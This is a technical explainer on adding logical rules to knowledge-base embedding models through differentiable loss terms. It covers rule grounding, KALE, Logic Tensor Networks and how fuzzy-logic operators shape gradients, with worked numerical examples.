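# Adding prior knowledge to learned embeddings through logical rules and rule templates, and the effect on generalisation

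## Embeddings, logical rules and what generalisation means here

Rule injection methods train a neural model on logical rules, which are general statements such as "every father is a parent", as well as on examples. The model represents each symbol, text or image as an embedding, a vector of real numbers that gradient descent adjusts during training. Training on the rules moves these vectors towards values whose predictions obey them. Most of the work concerns knowledge bases, which are large but always incomplete collections of facts of the form relation(entity, entity). Rocktäschel (2017), in *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing*, cites a 2014 count in which 71% of the people in Freebase, a collaborative knowledge base of general facts, had no recorded place of birth. Predicting which missing facts are true is called knowledge base completion, or link prediction.

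Suppose a knowledge base records fatherOf(Abe, Homer), fatherOf(Homer, Bart) and motherOf(Marge, Bart), and similar facts for a few thousand other families, but has only scattered entries for parentOf and grandparentOf. An embedding model learns similar vectors for relations that hold between many of the same pairs. If fatherOf and parentOf share many pairs in the training facts, the model will predict parentOf(Homer, Bart) even though nobody entered it. With only three recorded parentOf facts, the model has almost nothing to learn from, but the rule "if X is the father of Y, then X is a parent of Y" still implies a parentOf fact for every recorded father and child.

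Rules fail in other cases, such as Rocktäschel's example of a question about somebody's grandpa, put to a knowledge base that lists only grandfathers. A rule engine returns nothing unless a rule links the two words, but an embedding model trained on enough facts containing both will have placed them close together. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, made a similar comparison for classifiers. They noted that hand-written rules are rarely complete or correct and get harder to change as they interact, while programs that learn from examples handle rare cases badly even when the training set is large. They judged these flaws to be mostly complementary, which is why it makes sense to combine the two approaches.

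### How a link predictor scores a fact

A link predictor takes a candidate fact and returns a number, higher for more plausible facts (some papers flip the sign). Rocktäschel's rule-injection experiments start from matrix factorisation, which Riedel, Yao and colleagues, in *Relation Extraction with Matrix Factorization and Universal Schemas*, applied to facts found in text. Picture a table with a row for each pair of entities and a column for each relation, so that every cell is a possible fact. The model keeps one vector $\mathbf{v}_r$ for each relation and one vector $\mathbf{v}_{ij}$ for each pair, and scores the fact $r(i,j)$ as

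$$p_{r}(i,j) = \sigma(\mathbf{v}_r^\top \mathbf{v}_{ij}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The dot product measures how well the two vectors match, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. In an invented two-dimensional example, fatherOf has the vector (2, 0) and parentOf has (2, 1). If the pair (Homer, Bart) has the vector (1, 0.5), the dot products are 2 and 2.5, so fatherOf(Homer, Bart) scores 0.88 and parentOf(Homer, Bart) scores 0.92. If (Marge, Bart) has the vector (−1, 3), fatherOf(Marge, Bart) scores only 0.12, while parentOf(Marge, Bart) scores 0.73.

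Embeddings generalise because their vectors have limited capacity. In the newspaper dataset that Rocktäschel took over from Riedel and colleagues, the table has 41,913 rows for entity pairs and 4,111 columns for relations. Only 151 of these relations come from Freebase; the rest are text patterns such as "#2-co-founder-of-#1". Known facts fill 118,781 cells, fewer than one in a thousand. Vectors of 100 numbers cannot reproduce an arbitrary table of that size, so pairs with similar known facts get similar vectors, and a fact known for one pair raises the score of the same relation for its neighbours. *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?* (Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert, 2018) describes the number of dimensions as a way to control how cautious a model's inferences are. A model with fewer dimensions picks up more regularities but makes more unwarranted inferences, while one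 with too many may only reproduce the known facts.

Knowledge bases rarely list false facts, so false examples have to be generated for training. In *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, Bordes, Usunier and colleagues replace one entity in a known fact with a random one and train the model to score the known fact higher than the corrupted one by a margin. Some of the corrupted facts are actually true but missing from the knowledge base. A ranking loss of this kind reduces the effect of these errors because it only requires the recorded fact to score higher than the unrecorded one.

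Matrix factorisation gives a vector to each pair of entities. Most other link predictors give one to each entity, so a fact involves three vectors: $\mathbf{r}$ for the relation, $\mathbf{a}$ for the first entity and $\mathbf{b}$ for the second.

- TransE, the model of Bordes and colleagues, scores a fact as $-\lVert \mathbf{a} + \mathbf{r} - \mathbf{b} \rVert$: adding the relation's vector to the first entity's should land near the second's.
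- DistMult multiplies the three vectors position by position and sums, $\sum_k r_k a_k b_k$, so fatherOf(Homer, Bart) and fatherOf(Bart, Homer) always get the same score.
- ComplEx uses the same product with complex numbers, $\mathrm{Re}\big(\sum_k r_k a_k \bar{b}_k\big)$, where the bar (complex conjugation) lets the score change when the entities swap places.

The choice of formula also limits which rules a model can represent at all.

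### The logic

The rules come from function-free first-order logic, which has a small vocabulary. Constants name entities (Abe, Homer), variables (X, Y, Z) stand for any entity, and an atom applies a relation to constants or variables, as in parentOf(X, Bart). An atom without variables is ground, and a fact is a ground atom that the knowledge base lists as true. A rule joins atoms into a conditional:

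- fatherOf(X, Y) → parentOf(X, Y)
- motherOf(X, Y) → parentOf(X, Y)
- parentOf(X, Z) ∧ parentOf(Z, Y) → grandparentOf(X, Y)

The part before the arrow is the body, the part after it is the head, and ∧ means "and". (Papers on knowledge bases also call the first entity of a fact its "head", which is unrelated.) Every variable has an unwritten "for all", the universal quantifier. In the grandparent rule, Z occurs only in the body, so the rule means that X is a grandparent of Y if some Z is a child of X and a parent of Y.

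A definite rule has exactly one atom in its head. Horn rules include definite rules and constraints, whose head is simply "false". For example, the constraint fatherOf(X, Y) ∧ motherOf(X, Y) → false forbids anyone from being both father and mother of the same child. Rocktäschel works only with definite rules, but ontologies, the formal descriptions of a subject's concepts, often need more expressive rules. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert use the rule that every wife has some husband to whom she is married. Its head contains an existential quantifier ("there exists"), so it can imply the existence of a person whom the knowledge base does not name.

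Grounding a rule means replacing all its variables with constants. One grounding of the father rule is fatherOf(Homer, Bart) → parentOf(Homer, Bart). With five people, the father rule has 25 groundings and the grandparent rule has 125. With a thousand people, they have a million and a billion respectively. The counts stay finite because the logic has no function symbols. A function such as "the mother of" would generate endless new terms (the mother of Bart, the mother of the mother of Bart, and so on), any of which could replace a variable.

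A rule engine such as Prolog works by chaining. To prove grandparentOf(Abe, Bart), it searches for a rule with a matching head and then tries to prove the body, parentOf(Abe, Z) and parentOf(Z, Bart). Both follow from fatherOf facts when Z is Homer. At prediction time, an ordinary link predictor computes one score from a few vectors without any chaining, so anything the rules contribute must already be in those vectors.

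### Complete rules, templates and mined rules

In a complete rule, every relation is fixed before training, either by a person or from a human-made resource. Rocktäschel generated some of these rules from WordNet, a dictionary database that records which words are more general than others. Since "official" is more general than "diplomat", the text pattern "#1-diplomat-#2" implies "#1-official-#2". This produced 427 candidate rules, of which 36 remained after a manual check.

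A template specifies only the form of a rule, such as r₂(X, Z) ∧ r₃(Z, Y) → r₁(X, Y), and leaves the three relations open. Training selects the relations. On family data, it might select parentOf for both r₂ and r₃, and grandparentOf for r₁. The person who wrote the template contributed the idea that some relations compose, without specifying which.

Mined rules are written exactly like complete rules, but a program extracts them from the data. AnyBURL, the example used in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), learns explicit rules from a graph of facts and applies them to the same graph without using vectors. *Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Logics and Embeddings* (2022), a survey, divides the field by whether the logic is predefined. Mined rules fit partly in both groups, because the training procedure receives them ready-made but they come from the data rather than an outside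 source.

For the first set of tests, Rocktäschel trained a matrix factorisation model on all the training facts, used it to score every implication from one relation to a Freebase relation, and filtered the top 100 by hand down to 36. Those rules were then used to train another matrix factorisation model. The hand-filtering added some human knowledge, but most of the rules' content came from the training data. One test deletes the training facts of the Freebase relations and measures how well the model recovers them, and the rules help it recover some. A gain in that test is good evidence that injection can move the content of a rule into vectors, but much weaker evidence about the value of rules from an independent expert.

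### Four senses of generalisation

In the usual case, the model has to predict a missing fact about entities it has seen in training. For example, Homer and Bart both occur in the training facts, but parentOf(Homer, Bart) does not. If fatherOf(Homer, Bart) is in the training facts, the missing fact follows by deduction from the rule that fathers are parents, and a rule engine would find it too. If fatherOf(Homer, Bart) is also missing, the model has to predict it before the rule can help, which it can do using similarity between vectors. A score averaged over both kinds of test fact therefore mixes deduction with generalisation.

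Generalisation is harder when the relation itself has few or no training facts. A newly added relation such as grandparentOf still has a random vector, so its scores are random too, and only a rule connects it to the rest of the data. When Rocktäschel simulated this zero-shot case, plain matrix factorisation scored 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Generalisation can also involve new entities. *Cumulative Path-Level Semantic Reasoning for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) uses "inductive" for predicting facts about entities that never appeared in the graph. Suppose Bart gets a baby sister, Maggie. A rule engine can apply the grandparent rule to her immediately, because the rule's variables range over everyone. A standard embedding model has no vector for her. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) attributes this limitation to both embedding methods and early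 graph networks. Injecting rules does not remove it, because the model still needs a way to compute a vector for Maggie, for instance from a text description, as in several methods that Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert review. Whether the rule then holds for her vector depends on how it was injected. Matrix factorisation has a stricter version of the problem, because even two known entities have no pair vector if they never occurred together.

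The last sense of generalisation concerns relations that appear in no rule. For example, the WordNet rule from "#1-father-#2" to "#1-parent-#2" involves only text patterns. Freebase's own parent/child relation holds for many of the same pairs as the "parent" pattern, so a change to the pattern's vector can carry over to predictions about parent/child. Rocktäschel tested for this by injecting the 36 WordNet rules, none of which has a Freebase relation as its head, and scoring the model on Freebase relations alone. A rule engine given the same rules could not derive any of those test facts, so this is where combining rules and embeddings might do more than either does separately.

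### What the scores measure

Nearly all the evidence on knowledge base completion consists of ranking scores. To test parentOf(Homer, Bart), the evaluator hides Bart, scores parentOf(Homer, e) for every entity e, sorts the list and notes Bart's rank, then does the same with Homer hidden. Lisa is also Homer's child, so ranking her above Bart should not lower a model's score. Bordes and colleagues therefore remove all other known true facts from the list, which they call the filtered setting. On a Freebase sample with 14,951 entities, that change alone raised the share of correct answers that TransE ranked in the top ten from 34.9% to 47.1%.

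HITS@k is the fraction of test facts whose right answer ranks k or better, so HITS@10 is the fraction ranked in the top 10. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of one divided by the right answer's rank. If the right answers for three test facts rank 1, 2 and 10, HITS@1 is 33%, HITS@3 is 67%, HITS@10 is 100% and MRR is 0.53. Moving an answer from rank 2 to rank 1 raises MRR far more than moving it from 10 to 9.

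Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of the average precision scores for each relation. To compute average precision, the evaluator ranks all candidate pairs for a relation, finds the fraction of entries so far that are true at each true fact, and takes the mean of these fractions. If the true facts are ranked first and fourth, the fractions are 1 and 0.5, and the average precision is 0.75. Weighted MAP weights each relation by its number of true test facts, so a few large relations can dominate it. AUC-PR is the area under the curve of precision (the fraction of accepted facts that are true) against recall (the fraction of true facts that are accepted) as the acceptance threshold falls. It equals 1 when every true fact ranks above every false one.

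Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, warn against comparing such numbers across datasets of different sizes. Nations, a common benchmark, has 14 entities, so a random ordering puts the right answer in the top ten 71% of the time.

A more basic problem is that these scores treat every unrecorded fact as false and are computed without checking the logic. Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*, used an automated reasoner to sort candidate statements into those that follow from an ontology, those that it leaves open and those that contradict it. They then tested whether seven embedding models, including TransE, DistMult and ComplEx, ranked the groups in that order. Good ranking accuracy did not guarantee consistency with the logic, and no model met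 all their criteria. A higher MRR after rule injection therefore does not prove that the model's predictions follow the rule.

### From knowledge-based networks to embedded rules

Towell and Shavlik's system, KBANN, built a neural network from the rules. Supporting facts became input units, intermediate conclusions became hidden units and final conclusions became output units. The initial weights made the network classify exactly as the rules did, and extra links with near-zero weights let training correct the rules from examples. On two problems in DNA sequence analysis, the trained networks classified unseen examples better than systems that learned from examples alone. But the rules could not contain variables or cycles, and KBANN learned no vectors for its symbols, so it could not learn that fatherOf resembles parentOf. Later work on link prediction combined rules with learned vectors.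 In 2014 Rocktäschel and colleagues combined logic with matrix factorisation on toy data, and in 2015 they turned rules into extra loss terms for Freebase relations. A 2016 method by Demeester, Rocktäschel and Riedel constrained the relation vectors directly, without grounding the rules, and in 2017 Rocktäschel and Riedel built a differentiable theorem prover that fills in rule templates. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) still treats KBANN's kind of approach as a separate category, "structural constraining", which it lists beside penalties in the loss and embedding methods. Grounding remained a problem for years, and Ma, Colas and colleagues (2023) still gave it as a reason for a new method in *Simple Rule Injection for ComplEx Embeddings*.

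## Turning a rule into a loss term by filling in its variables

A link predictor gives every ground atom a number between 0 and 1. Rocktäschel, Singh and Riedel (2015), in *Injecting Logical Background Knowledge into Embeddings for Relation Extraction*, treat that number as the probability that the fact is true and compute the probability of a whole rule from the probabilities of its atoms. The calculation is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the vectors to make a rule more probable, just as it does for a recorded fact.

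### The truth value of one instance

Let A and B stand for the probabilities of two statements. The method replaces each logical operation with arithmetic:

- "not A" becomes 1 − A.
- "A and B" becomes the product AB.
- "A or B" becomes A + B − AB. This follows from the other two, because "A or B" is the same as "not (not A and not B)".

A rule is false only when its body is true and its head is false, so it is equivalent to "not body, or head". With B for the body's probability and H for the head's, the truth value of the rule is

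$$(1-B) + H - (1-B)H = B(H-1) + 1.$$

If B and H are exactly 0 or 1, the formula matches ordinary logic. It gives 0 when B = 1 and H = 0, and 1 in the other three cases. The loss is the negative logarithm of the truth value.

Suppose that, partway through training, the model gives fatherOf(Homer, Bart) a probability of 0.8 and parentOf(Homer, Bart) only 0.3. The truth value of this instance of the father rule is 0.8 × (0.3 − 1) + 1 = 0.44, and the loss is −ln 0.44, about 0.82. Raising the head to 0.9 would cut the loss to 0.08. Lowering the body to 0.1 would cut it to 0.07, so the model can also satisfy the rule by lowering the probability that Homer is Bart's father. The recorded fact fatherOf(Homer, Bart) has its own loss term, which penalises that change. How hard the gradient pushes each way depends on the formula chosen for "implies", which the next section covers.

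The chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to each vector. For an atom with probability $p = \sigma(\mathbf{v}_r^\top \mathbf{v}_{ij})$, the derivative of $p$ is $p(1-p)\mathbf{v}_r$ with respect to the pair's vector and $p(1-p)\mathbf{v}_{ij}$ with respect to the relation's vector. One instance of the father rule therefore changes the vectors of fatherOf, parentOf and the pair (Homer, Bart). After training, the model scores a fact without the rule, using a single dot product as before.

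The same arithmetic works for any variable-free formula, however deeply nested. For "A and not B implies C", the truth value is A(1 − B)(C − 1) + 1. But the experiments used only rules with a single atom in the body, and longer rules are poorly suited to matrix factorisation. For example, one instance of the grandparent rule needs vectors for (Abe, Homer), (Homer, Bart) and (Abe, Bart), but the last vector does not exist if Abe and Bart never occur together in a training fact.

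The calculation also needs probabilities, which a ranking loss doesn't supply because it only compares scores. Rocktäschel and colleagues therefore trained on the negative logarithm of each fact's probability. In his thesis, Rocktäschel lists this as a limitation of the method, because ranking losses work better for knowledge base completion.

### Grounding over all pairs, and sampling instead

So far the rule covers only Homer and Bart. To cover everyone, the method treats "for all" as one long "and" over every entity pair, which makes the truth value of the whole rule F a product. The logarithm turns that product into a sum:

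$$-\log \prod_{(i,j)} F(i,j) = -\sum_{(i,j)} \log F(i,j).$$

Each grounding thus becomes a separate loss term, and training can process these terms one at a time.

Filling in a rule's variables can produce a great many loss terms. In Rocktäschel's example, the rule isHuman(X) → isMortal(X) adds seven billion terms if the knowledge base lists seven billion humans. The newspaper dataset is much smaller, but grounding its 36 mined rules over all 41,913 entity pairs would give about 1.5 million terms, compared with 118,781 training facts. That count excludes pairs of entities that never occur together in the training data.

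Most of these terms would have little effect. For a random pair with a fatherOf probability of 0.02 and a parentOf probability of 0.01, the rule's truth value is already 0.98. Rocktäschel and colleagues therefore use only some of the groundings, a method the thesis calls stochastic grounding. For each rule, they take every pair for which at least one of the rule's atoms is a training fact, and add an equal number of random pairs with no such fact. If 200 pairs have a recorded fatherOf or parentOf fact, the father rule contributes 400 terms in each pass through the data instead of 41,913. With the random pairs, the rule also applies to facts that the model predicts but that are missing from the training data.

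The amount of computation now depends on how common a rule's relations are, so general rules need more than specialised ones. In practice the amount was small, and every model in the 2015 paper trained in under 15 minutes on a desktop processor.

Training on sampled pairs does not guarantee that a rule holds for the other pairs. In the previous section's invented example, fatherOf has the vector (2, 0) and parentOf has the vector (2, 1). For (Homer, Bart), whose vector is (1, 0.5), the father rule has a truth value of 0.93, so its loss is close to zero. But a pair with the vector (1, −3) would get 0.88 for fatherOf and only 0.27 for parentOf, which gives a truth value of 0.36. The head scores higher than the body only for pairs whose second coordinate is positive. If all the sampled pairs are of that kind, the loss does not reflect the rule's failure on other pairs.

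Changing the pair vectors makes this worse. Gradient descent can satisfy an instance by moving the vector of (Homer, Bart) while barely changing the two relation vectors, so the model learns something about Homer and Bart without learning anything about fathers. Rocktäschel and colleagues describe this as memorisation and suggest changing only the relation vectors, an idea that later led to lifted injection. Grounding the rule over every pair in the table would not fully solve the problem, because pairs added later would still be unchecked.

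Each rule has its own loss terms, and the method never explicitly chains rules together. Chained inferences can arise only from satisfying all the terms at once. If the model gives fatherOf(Homer, Bart) a probability near 1 and fully satisfies both "fathers are parents" and "parents are relatives", then it must also give relativeOf(Homer, Bart) a probability near 1. Training only approximates full satisfaction, because it minimises the sum of many competing terms.

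### The independence assumption

Multiplying two probabilities gives the probability of "A and B" only if A and B are independent. For example, "F and F" means the same as F, so if F has a probability of 0.8, "F and F" should too, but the product is 0.64. Rocktäschel and colleagues say that the product is valid only when the two formulas share no ground atoms, and otherwise treat it as an approximation.

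Rules with longer bodies often break that condition. If Mona is Homer's mother, the atom parentOf(Homer, Bart) appears in two instances of the grandparent rule, one about Abe and Bart and one about Mona and Bart. The product over all groundings then counts the uncertainty about that atom twice.

The father rule has no repeated atoms, but the independence assumption still affects it. Suppose the model gives both fatherOf and parentOf a probability of 0.5 for a pair of people. These probabilities are compatible with a rule that has no exceptions, since half of such pairs could be father and child and the other half unrelated. But the formula treats the two atoms as independent, which implies that in a quarter of such pairs, one person is the other's father but not their parent. The truth value is therefore 0.75 and the loss is 0.29, so gradient descent keeps pushing the two probabilities apart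 or towards the extremes even though they already fit the rule.

Rocktäschel defends the approximate gradients by noting that they still improved predictions. Replacing the product with the smaller of the two values would give "F and F" the same value as F, since the minimum of 0.8 and 0.8 is 0.8, but it changes how the network learns. Lifted injection avoids the problem for simple implications by requiring only that the head score at least as high as the body.

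### Before, during or after training

A rule can also influence predictions without becoming part of the loss. Rocktäschel and colleagues compared applying the same rules at three different points. Suppose the knowledge base records fatherOf(Homer, Bart) but not fatherOf(Abe, Homer), and the text pattern "#1-dad-of-#2" leads the model to give the missing fact a probability of 0.8.

**Before training**, a rule engine applies the rules to the recorded facts until no new facts follow. The model then trains as usual on the original data plus these new facts. In the example, the engine adds parentOf(Homer, Bart). This method takes little compute, works with any link predictor and any loss, and doesn't require an arithmetic version of logic. But the engine uses only recorded facts, so it adds nothing about Abe.

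During training, the rule loss also applies to predicted facts. A predicted probability of 0.8 for fatherOf(Abe, Homer) is enough for the loss to raise the probability of parentOf(Abe, Homer). The updated relation vectors can then affect predictions for relations that no rule mentions.

After training, the engine applies the rules to both the recorded and the predicted facts. It derives parentOf(Abe, Homer), but it has to check the body of every rule against every row of the table, which Rocktäschel and colleagues say takes a lot of computation. The vectors don't change, so predictions for relations outside the rules don't improve.

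Adding facts before training has another weakness, which concerns the direction of a rule. Every new parentOf fact belongs to a pair that already has a fatherOf fact, so the two relations share more pairs and their vectors become more alike. The model may then learn that parents are fathers as well as that fathers are parents. To test for this, Rocktäschel and colleagues computed the average truth value of their rules and of the reversed rules, over all rules and table cells:

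| Method | Rule as written | Rule reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation without rules | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Facts added before training | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Rule loss during training | 0.97 | 0.49 |

They conclude that only the rule loss captures the direction of the implications. The first column is weak evidence, because a rule counts as nearly true wherever its body is improbable, and even the model without rules scores 0.94. The drop to 0.49 is much larger, but inflated head scores may explain part of it. By the truth formula, 0.49 means that the head's probability times one minus the body's averages 0.51. If that average covers every pair in the table, the model gives the head relations an average probability of at least 0.51, although very few pairs can really stand in any of them. A ranking metric would not reveal this inflation.

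The rule loss also gave the most accurate predictions when the Freebase relations had few or no training facts, as a later section describes.

Another option is to build the ground rules into the network itself. *Enhancing Embedding Representations of Biomedical Data using Logic Knowledge* (Diligenti, Giannini and colleagues, 2023) does this with a model called a Relational Reasoning Network. An ordinary link predictor first computes a vector for each ground atom. Each ground rule is a node connected to its atoms. It combines their vectors with a small neural network and sends the result back to update them. Repeating this step lets one conclusion feed into another rule. The network learns how much weight to give these messages, so it can ignore a rule that does not help. However, it still needs the ground rules at prediction time, whereas Rocktäschel's model can discard them. The paper applies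 the model to a biomedical graph of 7,262 genes, chemicals and diseases, using rules that a program mined from the data. A rule with three variables has about 383 billion possible groundings in this graph, so a practical system has to select among them.

### KALE: ground rules with a vector for each entity

KALE, which Shu Guo and colleagues published in 2016, applies the same arithmetic to TransE. TransE has a vector for each entity, so it can also score pairs that never occur together, which makes rules with two atoms in the body practical. For example, KALE can evaluate the grandparent rule for Abe, Homer and Bart using their three vectors and the vectors of the two relations.

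TransE scores are distances, so KALE first converts them to values between 0 and 1:

$$1 - \frac{\lVert \mathbf{a} + \mathbf{r} - \mathbf{b} \rVert_1}{3\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. KALE limits each vector to a length of at most 1. The coordinates of such a vector have absolute values that sum to at most $\sqrt{d}$, so the three vectors together can never push the fraction above 1.

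KALE then computes the truth value of each ground rule with the product formulas and trains on facts and rules with the same margin loss, much as TransE does for facts. It pairs each ground rule with a corrupted version whose head contains a random relation, for example "if Homer is Bart's father, then Homer is the capital of Bart". The true version has to score higher than the corrupted one by a fixed amount.

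The number of groundings is a bigger problem here than in matrix factorisation. On the Freebase sample with 14,951 entities, a rule with two variables has about 224 million groundings and a rule with three has over three trillion. KALE therefore trains only on selected groundings that involve known facts, so again there is no guarantee that the rule holds for the rest.

In a follow-up paper, *Knowledge Graph Embedding with Iterative Guidance from Soft Rules* (2017), Guo, Wang and colleagues criticise most earlier methods for injecting rules only once and ignoring how inference and embedding learning could improve each other. They also object that these methods assume rules without exceptions, which usually take a lot of manual work to write or check. Their own method alternates between inference and embedding learning, and is one of the teacher methods discussed later.

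### Logic Tensor Networks: function symbols and whole formulas

Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) apply the idea to a much larger part of first-order logic. The user writes a set of formulas, which can include facts, rules, "there exists" statements and function symbols, and training adjusts all the vectors and networks to make the formulas as true as possible together. (Papers on LTN use "grounding" for the assignment of vectors and networks to symbols, and "instantiation" for filling in variables. Here grounding keeps the second meaning.)

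A constant such as Bart is a vector, either learned or taken from data such as an image. A relation is a network that takes the vectors of its arguments and returns a value between 0 and 1. A function symbol is a function from vectors to vectors. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2016), which set out the first version of this approach, uses a linear transformation for each function symbol. To evaluate parentOf(mother(X), X) for Bart, the system applies the "mother" function to Bart's vector and passes the result to the parentOf network together with Bart's own vector, so Bart's mother does not need to be a named entity.

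In LTN, a variable ranges only over a finite list of individuals that the user supplies, which avoids the endless terms that function symbols would otherwise generate. The system computes the vector for mother(Bart) when a formula contains that term, but never substitutes it for X unless the user adds it to the list. "For all" therefore means "for all the individuals on the list", and a formula may not hold for others.

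Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, a fuller account under the same main title, evaluate a formula on every combination of the listed individuals. With three values for X and two for Y, this gives a table of six truth values. They use the same product and implication formulas as Rocktäschel, but replace the product over all groundings with a kind of average:

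$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i)^p\right)^{1/p},$$

where $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the truth values of the groundings and $p$ controls strictness. Suppose nine groundings have a truth value of 1 and the tenth has 0. The formula gives 0.90 for $p=1$, 0.68 for $p=2$ and 0.32 for $p=6$, and approaches the minimum as $p$ grows. A product would give 0, and its negative logarithm would be infinite. The average suits rules that have exceptions, and the user can set a different $p$ for each rule.

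Training uses small batches to limit computation, but with 64 individuals in a batch, a rule with three variables still has 262,144 combinations. Badreddine and colleagues provide two ways to reduce this number. Diagonal quantification pairs only items at the same position in two lists, which is enough to match images with their labels. A guarded quantifier skips combinations that fail a given condition. In one task, the network is trained on pairs of handwritten digit images labelled only with their sum. If the sum is 3, the guard leaves four of the 100 possible pairs of digits. On batches of 32 examples, a test step took 3.44 milliseconds, compared with 1.45 for a network without the logic.

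In a small example of how LTN learns embeddings from rules, 14 people each get a vector of five numbers, initially random. The knowledge base records who smokes and who is friends with whom, but records who has cancer for only one of two groups. The rules include "smoking causes cancer", "friendship is mutual", "everyone has a friend" and "friends of smokers smoke". The rules and facts cannot all be true, since two people in the first group smoke and do not have cancer. After training, the model predicted cancer for the smokers in the second group, for which it had no cancer facts. Its predictions differed slightly from the recorded facts about the two smokers without cancer, and only partly followed the rule about friends of smokers, which conflicted with many recorded facts. With only 14 people, the system could check all 196 groundings of every two-variable rule. The example has no held-out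 test facts, so it does not measure generalisation.

Badreddine and colleagues also show why a formula that scores highly after training may not follow from the rules. They trained a system on the single formula "A or B", starting with both values at 0. All ten runs ended with A and B both at 1, because raising either value improves the formula's score. Anyone who then queried A would wrongly conclude that "A or B" implies A. When they instead searched for a counterexample by lowering A while keeping "A or B" true, they found one, with A at 0 and B at 1.

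*sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026) extends LTN to ordered data by adding variables that range over time steps, positions in a sequence or nodes in a graph. Users can then write a rule that if a property holds at one time step, it also holds at the next. A guard restricts this rule to pairs of consecutive steps, so a video of 20 frames needs 19 groundings instead of 400.

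## How the choice of truth function changes what the network learns

The product formula for "implies" is one of several that match ordinary logic when every truth value is exactly 0 or 1. Between 0 and 1, the formulas give different values and have different slopes. Gradient descent follows the slopes, so two losses with the same set of perfect solutions can lead a network to different solutions in that set.

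### Three versions of "and" and "implies"

In fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, a t-norm is a formula that can stand in for "and". It gives the same result whatever the order of its inputs, never falls when an input rises, and returns A for "A and true". Three t-norms are standard, and each can be used to define "implies" in two ways.

| Version | A and B | B implies H, or-form | B implies H, residual form |
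|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(A, B) | max(1 − B, H) | 1 if B ≤ H, otherwise H |
| Product | AB | 1 − B + BH | 1 if B ≤ H, otherwise H/B |
| Łukasiewicz | max(A + B − 1, 0) | min(1 − B + H, 1) | min(1 − B + H, 1) |

The or-form rewrites the rule as "not B, or H", which is how Rocktäschel and colleagues arrived at their formula. The residual form is the largest value x for which "B and x" is no truer than H. It reaches 1 as soon as the head scores as high as the body, so a pair with 0.3 for fatherOf and 0.4 for parentOf satisfies the father rule completely. (Papers call the two forms S-implications and R-implications.)

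### Where the gradient goes

The or-form of the product implication has very simple slopes:

$$T = 1 - B + BH, \qquad \frac{\partial T}{\partial H} = B, \qquad \frac{\partial T}{\partial B} = H - 1.$$

Training raises the truth value of a rule's head more strongly the closer its body is to true. This corresponds to modus ponens, as in "he is the father, so he is a parent". Training also lowers the body's truth value more strongly the closer the head is to false, which corresponds to modus tollens, as in "he is not a parent, so he cannot be the father".

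Take two pairs partway through training. For (Homer, Bart), the model gives fatherOf 0.8 and parentOf 0.3. For (Abe, Bart), who are grandfather and grandson, it gives 0.1 and 0.05. The slopes of the five formulas are:

| Formula | Homer–Bart: head | Homer–Bart: body | Abe–Bart: head | Abe–Bart: body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, or-form | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.1 | −0.95 |
| Product, residual | 1.25 | −0.47 | 10 | −5 |
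| Gödel, or-form | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Gödel, residual | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

With the or-form of the product, training makes the Abe–Bart instance true almost entirely by lowering the truth value of its body, which happens to be correct because Abe is not Bart's father. The residual form of Gödel can only raise parentOf(Abe, Bart), which is wrong. The residual form of the product also raises it, with a slope of 10.

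Lowering the truth value of the rule's body is less desirable for Homer and Bart. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, give the example of an object that a network rates 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black", with the rule that all ravens are black. Following the product gradient to a maximum can end at 1 for "black" but only about 0.3 for "raven". If the truth values of the body, $B$, and the head, $H$, can move freely in tiny steps, $B^2 - (1-H)^2$ stays constant along such a path. For Homer and Bart, fatherOf would therefore fall from 0.8 to 0.39 as parentOf rose from 0.3 to 1. The loss term for a recorded fact counteracts that fall, but a body that the model only predicts has no such term.

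The larger difficulty is the number of pairs like Abe and Bart. Most pairs of people are neither father and child nor parent and child, just as most things are neither ravens nor black. In the matrix factorisation model, the negative logarithm and the sigmoid also affect the size of each push. Homer and Bart's instance pushes the dot product for parentOf up by 0.38 times the learning rate and the one for fatherOf down by 0.25 times the learning rate. For Abe and Bart, the corresponding figures are 0.005 and 0.09. Together, five pairs like Abe and Bart push fatherOf down by more than Homer and Bart's instance pushes parentOf up, and a full grounding would contain thousands of such pairs. Rocktäschel and colleagues limited their number by sampling only as many random pairs as related ones.

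### Gradients that vanish or reach only one atom

Van Krieken and colleagues examined the slopes of a large set of fuzzy formulas and ruled out many of them because of two defects. Some formulas have a vanishing gradient, meaning their slope is zero over a range of inputs. Others are single-passing, which means at most one input has a non-zero slope at a time, so the network computes every truth value but learns from at most one.

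The residual forms have zero gradient whenever the head scores at least as high as the body, which is the case for half of all possible inputs. If a network scores an object 0.499 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black", both classifications are uncertain, but the rule that ravens are black provides no training signal.

These defects are most harmful in the formula for "for all", because it combines many groundings. Extending the Łukasiewicz "and" to n groundings gives a slope of zero unless their average truth value exceeds (n − 1)/n. Only 1/n! of possible inputs have a nonzero slope, or about one in 3.6 million for ten groundings. Extending the Gödel "and" gives the minimum, so only the grounding with the lowest truth value receives any gradient. That grounding may be a genuine exception to the rule, such as a raven painted red.

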